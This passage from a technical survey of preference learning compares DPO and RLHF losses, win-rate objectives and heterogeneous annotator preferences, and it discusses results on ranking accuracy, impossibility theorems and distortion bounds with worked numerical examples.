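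*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* calculates how far the loss on a pair must fall before the policy makes the better response more likely than the worse one. If the reference policy makes the worse response e^c times as likely as the better one, the threshold is −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.554 if the worse response is 20 times as likely, and to 0.0067 if c = 50, which is plausible for long texts.

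The researchers measured how often four open models from 2023 and early 2024, including Llama 2 Chat and a version of Zephyr trained with DPO, gave the preferred response the higher probability. On one dataset, the models did so in only 40% to 42% of pairs, or 53% to 54% after an adjustment for length. Perfect training would have reached 93% to 99% without the adjustment, at the median of the β values the researchers tried. Those ideal figures may be too high, because the calculation treats a preference as almost certain when all annotators agreed on it. In a separate experiment, when the validation loss reached its minimum, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ordered wrongly.

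These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they don't show that the models wrote bad responses. Suppose a policy gives each of 990 good responses a probability of 0.1% and one bad response a probability of 1%. It ranks the bad response above every good one, but it writes a good response 99% of the time. In the same study, ranking accuracy and the quality of the model's writing improved together early in DPO training, but later accuracy kept rising while quality fell.

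### What the loss does to the policy

A policy can order every pair of responses correctly but give the two responses almost equal probabilities, so it can still often produce bad responses. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) therefore measures the KL divergence between the learned policy and a benchmark policy that minimises the expected loss on every pair at once. If the logistic link is correct and the scores are relative to the reference policy, the benchmark is the ideal KL-regularised policy.

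They prove an upper bound on this divergence. The bound shrinks as the excess loss falls, and it grows if the data cover the benchmark's responses poorly or if the loss has little curvature. Curvature matters because a flat loss barely changes when the score difference is wrong. The logistic loss has a curvature of 0.25 at a score difference of 0 but only 0.007 at a difference of 5. The squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere, which Agarwal and colleagues consider an advantage.

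The theorem doesn't settle which loss is better under an unknown link, because it assumes that a benchmark policy exists, and that requires something different of annotators for each loss. For the logistic loss, the log-odds of their choices must be differences of scores. For the squared loss, 2η − 1 must be a difference of scores, which would follow from a linear link. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the linear assumption is less realistic, and they give a version of the theorem for benchmarks that fit only approximately.

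In one experiment, a 770-million-parameter model was trained to write summaries with either the logistic or the squared loss, and a larger language model judged the results. The summaries improved at a similar rate under both losses at first. After about 2,000 steps, the logistic-loss policies collapsed, while the squared-loss policies stayed stable. By the end, the average difference in log-ratios had reached 73 under the logistic loss, where that loss's curvature was 0.0007, but had stayed below 5 under the squared loss.

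Training with the logistic loss went wrong even though it ordered the training pairs correctly. The preferred responses lost much less probability than the rejected ones, so the gap between them kept growing in the right direction. But both kinds lost nearly all their probability, which must have gone to responses outside the data. Tang and colleagues had found little difference between losses once they tuned β for each. The two findings are compatible if the choice of loss mainly affects how long training can safely continue.

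### Win rate as the target

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, propose judging policies by win rate, which is how often annotators prefer a policy's response to an opponent's. They set two requirements for any measure of a policy. When each side can give only one response, the measure must increase with η, the probability that annotators prefer the policy's response. It must also weight prompts and responses by how often they occur, including how often the policy writes each response. They prove that the only measures meeting both requirements are averages of h(η), where the evaluator can choose any increasing function h. Ordinary win rate is the case h(η) = η.

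Pairwise accuracy fails the second requirement because it counts a pair even if the policy would never write either response. The DPO loss has the same problem. Suppose the reference policy writes A and B with probability 45% each and C with probability 10%. A beats B 80% of the time and C 95% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. The training data contain only comparisons of A with B. If training changes the probabilities to 20% for A, 2% for B and 78% for C, the DPO loss with β = 0.5 falls from 0.693 to 0.505, close to its minimum of 0.500. The policy ranks A and B correctly, but it now usually writes C, and its win rate against the reference falls from 50% to 24%.

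A developer can measure win rate without knowing the link, by asking annotators to compare new responses. But the policy with the higher win rate can have the lower average reward. If an opponent's responses always have a reward of 1 and annotators follow the saturating link from the first section, a policy that always earns 2 wins 68% of comparisons. A policy that earns 0 half the time and 10 otherwise wins only 61%, although its average reward is 5. A different h could reverse this verdict, but the evaluator can't determine which h to use from comparisons alone.

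Zhang and Ranganath prove that under the Bradley–Terry model, the optimal unrestrained policy is the same for every h and every opponent. This extends to any strictly increasing link because, by strong stochastic transitivity, the best response does at least as well as any other against every opponent. The order of responses is therefore enough to determine the optimal policy when the policy is unrestrained and can always give the best response. Reward sizes matter once the developer limits the divergence or the model can't treat each prompt separately.

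Optimising win rate directly has so far worked less well than the theory suggests. Zhang and Ranganath tried several versions of h, four values of β and three ways of estimating preferences, on two datasets. Win rates against the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%, and no version was consistently best. Even using the simulated judge's exact preference probabilities didn't reliably help. Win rate tracked how far training had reduced the loss more closely than it tracked any of these choices, so in these experiments the difficulty of optimisation mattered more than the exact target.

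### Testing whether order is enough

A developer can test this for a particular use by keeping the order of the rewards and changing their sizes. For example, one could score several responses to each prompt, replace the scores with ranks, and train one policy on the scores and another on the ranks. Annotators would then compare new responses from the two policies at the same divergence from the reference. If the policies did equally well, the sizes of the learned rewards would add nothing. Razin and colleagues' compressed reward is close to this design, but they tested how fast the policy improved, not how good it was at a fixed divergence.

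If the scores did no better than the ranks, the reason might be that the learned sizes are wrong, so the test would be more informative with a reward known to have the right sizes. Such rewards exist when outcomes have natural units, such as the time a program takes to run or the cost of a mistake. With them, the developer could also check whether a policy with a higher win rate does worse on the few prompts where errors are expensive. For best-of-n, the developer can skip this test and check whether the reward model ranks the best of the language model's own responses highest.

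## Annotators who disagree, and data that no single link describes

Methods that estimate the link, or use only order information, still assume that all annotators share one reward. But annotators can disagree without either being mistaken, as when one wants short answers and another wants long ones. Pooling their choices mixes two rewards into a single preference probability η, and it isn't obvious which ordering training should then recover.

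### A majority for one response, a higher average for the other

Suppose 70% of annotators favour y1 by 1 unit of reward, 30% favour y2 by 10, and all choose with a logistic link. The larger group picks y1 73% of the time and the smaller group almost never does, so y1 wins 51% of comparisons. But the average reward difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, which favours y2. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give nearly the same example and point out that standard training will still choose y1 however strong the minority's preference is.

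No loss can fix this if each annotator makes one comparison and the dataset doesn't record who made it. In a different population where everyone favours y1 by 0.047, y1 still wins 51% of comparisons, but now it also has the higher average reward. The two populations produce identical data, so any loss has the same minimiser for both, and that minimiser must give the wrong ordering for one of them. Knowing the link doesn't help, since it is logistic in both populations.

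Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, divide annotators into types, each with its own reward, and prove that for any continuous link, no algorithm can learn the order of average rewards from anonymous comparisons. One of their proofs works by dilution. If we multiply everyone's rewards by 100 and add indifferent people until the original group makes up 1% of the total, the average rewards don't change, but 99% of the annotators now choose at random. With more dilution, the data approach coin flips whatever the order of average rewards is, so no fixed number of comparisons is enough to learn it.

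Shirali and colleagues also explain why they chose the average as the target. A type's choices determine its rewards only up to an added constant. A rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off type depends on these constants, because adding 5 to all of one type's rewards can make another type the worst off. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards avoid this problem, and giving each person equal weight leads to the average.

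The average still depends on a questionable comparison of how much different people care. The only evidence that the minority cares ten times as much is that its members choose more consistently, and careful annotators with mild preferences would do the same. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) instead assumes one shared reward and multiplies the reward difference by each worker's reliability, a number between −1 and 1. In the 70–30 example, this model would have to give one group a negative reliability, as if its members were picking the worse response.

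### The majority and other targets

Anonymous comparisons do reveal which response the majority prefers, so a developer could aim for the majority order instead. But that order may not exist. Suppose three equally large groups have these rewards:

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Every annotator has consistent rewards and a logistic link, but across the population A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 64% of the time. No single reward with an increasing link can produce this cycle, so none describes the population.

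Standard training avoids cycles by ranking responses roughly by average win rate, as the Borda count does. When annotators want different things, that ranking can change with the mix of opponents, even if every response faces the same mix. Shirali and colleagues looked for such changes in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treating political groups as types. Changing how often each answer option appeared as an opponent could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. The comparisons were hypothetical, and the researchers inferred each group's rewards from the share of its members who chose each option, so they counted all disagreement within a group as noise.

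Another option is to reproduce the disagreement itself. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward functions and weight them so that, on every pair, the total weight of those that score y1 higher matches the share of annotators who prefer y1. In the 70–30 example, reward functions with 51% of the weight would score y1 higher. This target depends only on η, so anonymous data are sufficient in principle. Halpern and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/ε reward functions are enough for a mean squared error of ε. However, finding a perfect match is NP-hard, and the developer still has to decide which reward function's policy answers which user.

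### What repeated labels reveal

If the data records who made each comparison, repeated labels can distinguish populations that single labels cannot. In the 70–30 example, someone who judges the same pair twice picks the same response 72% of the time, while two different people agree 50% of the time. If everyone instead favoured y1 by 0.047, both figures would be 50%.

Shirali and colleagues use this information to correct DPO. Let m be the average reward difference on a pair and V its variance across types. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

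η ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V.

DPO keeps only σ(m), which is accurate when annotators agree. The corrected version also includes a term for the variance, V. To estimate V, the developer trains a second model on pairs of comparisons by the same person to predict how likely that person is to make both choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator that minimises a sum of losses over anonymous comparisons can recover V.

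In a small simulation with three types, DPO favoured a compromise with a lower average reward. The corrected loss moved the policy towards the two responses with the highest average reward, and strengthening the correction beyond what the theory suggests moved it further.

The expansion works best when disagreement is mild. In the 70–30 example, the corrected formula matches the 51% win rate at score differences of −1.95, 0.09 and 1.87. Only the first has the same sign as the true average of −2.3, and the loss does not favor it over the other two.

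More labels from each person don't remove the problem entirely. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that for any fixed number d of repeated comparisons per person, two populations can have opposite orders by average reward and still produce the same data. The d comparisons determine only the first d moments of the distribution of choice probabilities across people. The average reward depends on the log-odds of those probabilities, so a finite number of moments doesn't determine it.

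### A consistent loss that discards most of the labels

If the developer knows the types and collects a label from each type on every pair, a simple loss recovers the policy that is best for the average reward. Suppose there are k equally common types with logistic links. When all k choose the same response, the odds that they chose y1 rather than y2 are the product of their individual odds. The log-odds are therefore the sum of the k reward differences, or k times the average difference. Shirali and colleagues discard the pairs on which the types disagree and apply the loss −log σ(ku) to the rest, where u is the DPO score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

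This can waste a lot of data. Suppose the 70–30 population is represented by ten types, seven favouring y1 by 1 and three favouring y2 by 10. The differences sum to −23, so when the types are unanimous they almost certainly choose y2, the response favoured on average. But they are unanimous only about once in 10,000 sets of ten labels, so each usable comparison takes about 100,000 labels.

Shirali and colleagues prove that any loss that recovers the best policy must ignore every pair on which the annotator types disagree. The result holds if there are more than three types, their links are logistic, and the loss depends on the pair only through the trained and reference policies' probabilities.

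The proof uses a condition that every consistent loss must satisfy. On every pair, and for all possible choice probabilities, the expected slope of the loss must be zero when the score difference equals the average reward difference. The proof considers four annotator types. One is almost certain to choose y1 and another is equally certain to choose y2, so their reward differences cancel and the average depends only on the other two types.

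Suppose these two are indifferent at first, and then the first comes to favour y1 with odds of 9 to 1 and the second comes to favour y2 with the same odds. The average is still zero, so the correct score difference hasn't changed. But the chance that the first picks y1 and the second picks y2 has risen from 25% to 81%. If that combination of labels had a non-zero slope, the change would move the minimum away from the correct score. Considering all such changes shows that the slope must be zero for every two-against-two split. A similar argument with only one uncertain type extends this to three-against-one splits.

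The theorem rules out a single loss that trains the policy directly, but a developer can still train a separate reward model for each type, average their rewards and use the average to relabel the comparisons. This method uses the split decisions, but it requires training and storing one model per type.

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous loss with Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's human-preference data, which they relabelled using three artificial annotator types that preferred long, short and medium texts. For each pair, they redrew the three labels until all of them matched. Agreement with the average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. The test confirms that the loss has the right target, but it doesn't account for the labels discarded during redrawing.

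### How much average reward training can lose

Training can't always find the response with the highest average reward, and distortion measures how far short it may fall. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each user utilities between 0 and 1, and assume that the user prefers y1 to y2 with probability σ(b(u1 − u2)), where b sets how closely choices follow utilities. Distortion is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the learned policy, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 2 means that the learned policy may achieve only half the average utility that was possible.

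They prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)),

even with unlimited users. This is 1.08 for b = 1 and 2.53 for b = 5.

The proof uses an example in which the best response wins only half of its comparisons. Let b = 5, and suppose about 2.5% of users assign a utility of 1 to response A and 0 to everything else. The rest assign 0 to A and 0.01 to everything else. The few strong preferences for A exactly balance the many weak ones against it, so every pair splits 50–50 and the data don't distinguish A from the other responses. Yet A's average utility is 2.53 times that of any other response. With many responses to choose from, a method has almost no chance of picking A.

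For small b the loss is slight, because the logistic curve is nearly straight over the range of utilities, so average choices track average utilities. Noisy individual choices can therefore make average utility easier to recover, if there are enough of them.

Methods also differ in how close they come to the limit. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, so it doesn't need a single reward. For large b, the guarantees are roughly:

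| Method | No limit on divergence | KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, at best | b/2 | b/2 |
| Nash learning | b/2 | b/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | between b and order b² | at least exponential in b |

The exponential loss starts from a reversal like the earlier ones, where frequent comparisons with a third response, C, make the logistic fit misorder A and B. If the reference policy almost never writes C, the KL limit leaves the trained policy to choose mainly between A and B, and it picks the worse one. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF may have no upper limit for a given b when developers choose the two responses in a comparison jointly rather than independently. They leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy, which is a natural way to collect data.

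### Separating a coarse representation from disagreement

Wrong forecasts from a reward model don't necessarily come from disagreement. The model may also fail to distinguish responses that annotators treat differently. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate these causes for reward models that convert each response into an embedding and compute a score from it. Let η̃ be the average of η over all pairs that have the same embeddings. The excess logistic loss is then exactly

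average KL(η ‖ η̃) + average KL(η̃ ‖ σ(score difference)).

The first term, the embedding loss, measures the information that the embedding discards. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly a single score per response fits what remains.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. An embedding that distinguishes all three responses has no embedding loss, but the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the agreement loss is 0.057 per comparison. An embedding that treats all three as identical has no agreement loss, but its embedding loss is 0.057 per comparison.

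Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the agreement cost that grows with the square of triangle-curl. In their model every annotator has a logistic link, so all the curl comes from differences between annotators. In real data, curl could also come from a shared link that isn't logistic, so a high agreement cost doesn't prove that people disagree about what is good. A clear majority cycle, as in the three-group example, is stronger evidence that they do.

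They measured both terms on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot dialogues. As the embeddings became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their sum was often lowest at an intermediate embedding size. They conclude that richer representations can make reward models worse. But if the scoring function is unrestricted and the data unlimited, extra detail can't raise the lowest attainable sum, because the function doesn't have to use it. The rise in the sum at larger sizes probably reflects limited data or imperfect fitting.

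### When disagreement is mostly noise

The impossibility results allow any pattern of disagreement, including a small group with extreme preferences. But many annotators may share a rough idea of what makes a good answer and differ from it in both directions, and a single link can sometimes describe their pooled choices. Suppose annotators' reward differences on a pair are normally distributed around an average of t, with a standard deviation of 2. If each annotator has a logistic link, y1 wins 77% of comparisons at t = 2, instead of the 88% it would win if everyone agreed. The pooled probability still increases with t and equals one half at t = 0. If the spread is the same for every pair, the population has a single link, flatter than the logistic, and the results for an unknown link apply.

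Aouad and colleagues prove a version that doesn't require equal spreads. If disagreement is symmetric around the average, the majority on every pair favours the response with the higher average reward, and minimising the 0-1 loss recovers that order. Disagreement in the 70–30 example isn't symmetric, because the minority is much further from the average than the majority is.

The logistic loss can go wrong even under symmetry. Aouad and colleagues show that when rewards are linear and feature differences are normally distributed, the logistic fit is a weighted average of people's reward coefficients, with less weight on people who choose more decisively. For example, with standard normal features, someone whose preferences are ten times as strong as another person's has only about twice as much influence on the fit.

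Their experiment gives some idea of how much this matters. They used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 200 people from survey answers and recorded each one's preferences on 43,834 response pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. With 200,000 training comparisons, the standard logistic fit disagreed with the average reward on about 13% of pairs. A smooth approximation to the 0-1 loss reduced this to just under 8%, even though disagreement in the data wasn't exactly symmetric. The simulated people may differ from one another less than real people do, because one language model produced all their choices.

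The Pew results also partly support the reply, because the ranking didn't depend on the mix of opponents for about 80% of questions. Other disagreement may only reflect how developers ask for judgements. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether split choices reflect lasting differences between people, or whether some annotators would have answered differently if they hadn't had to pick one response. If half the annotators consider two responses equal and choose at random, their choices don't show that they want different things.

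A shared reward is also more plausible within a group than across a whole population. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to policies that can treat overlapping groups of users differently. They prove that a group's distortion approaches 1 as the data grow if almost all its members share a favourite response and the policy is free to give it. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, versus 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.
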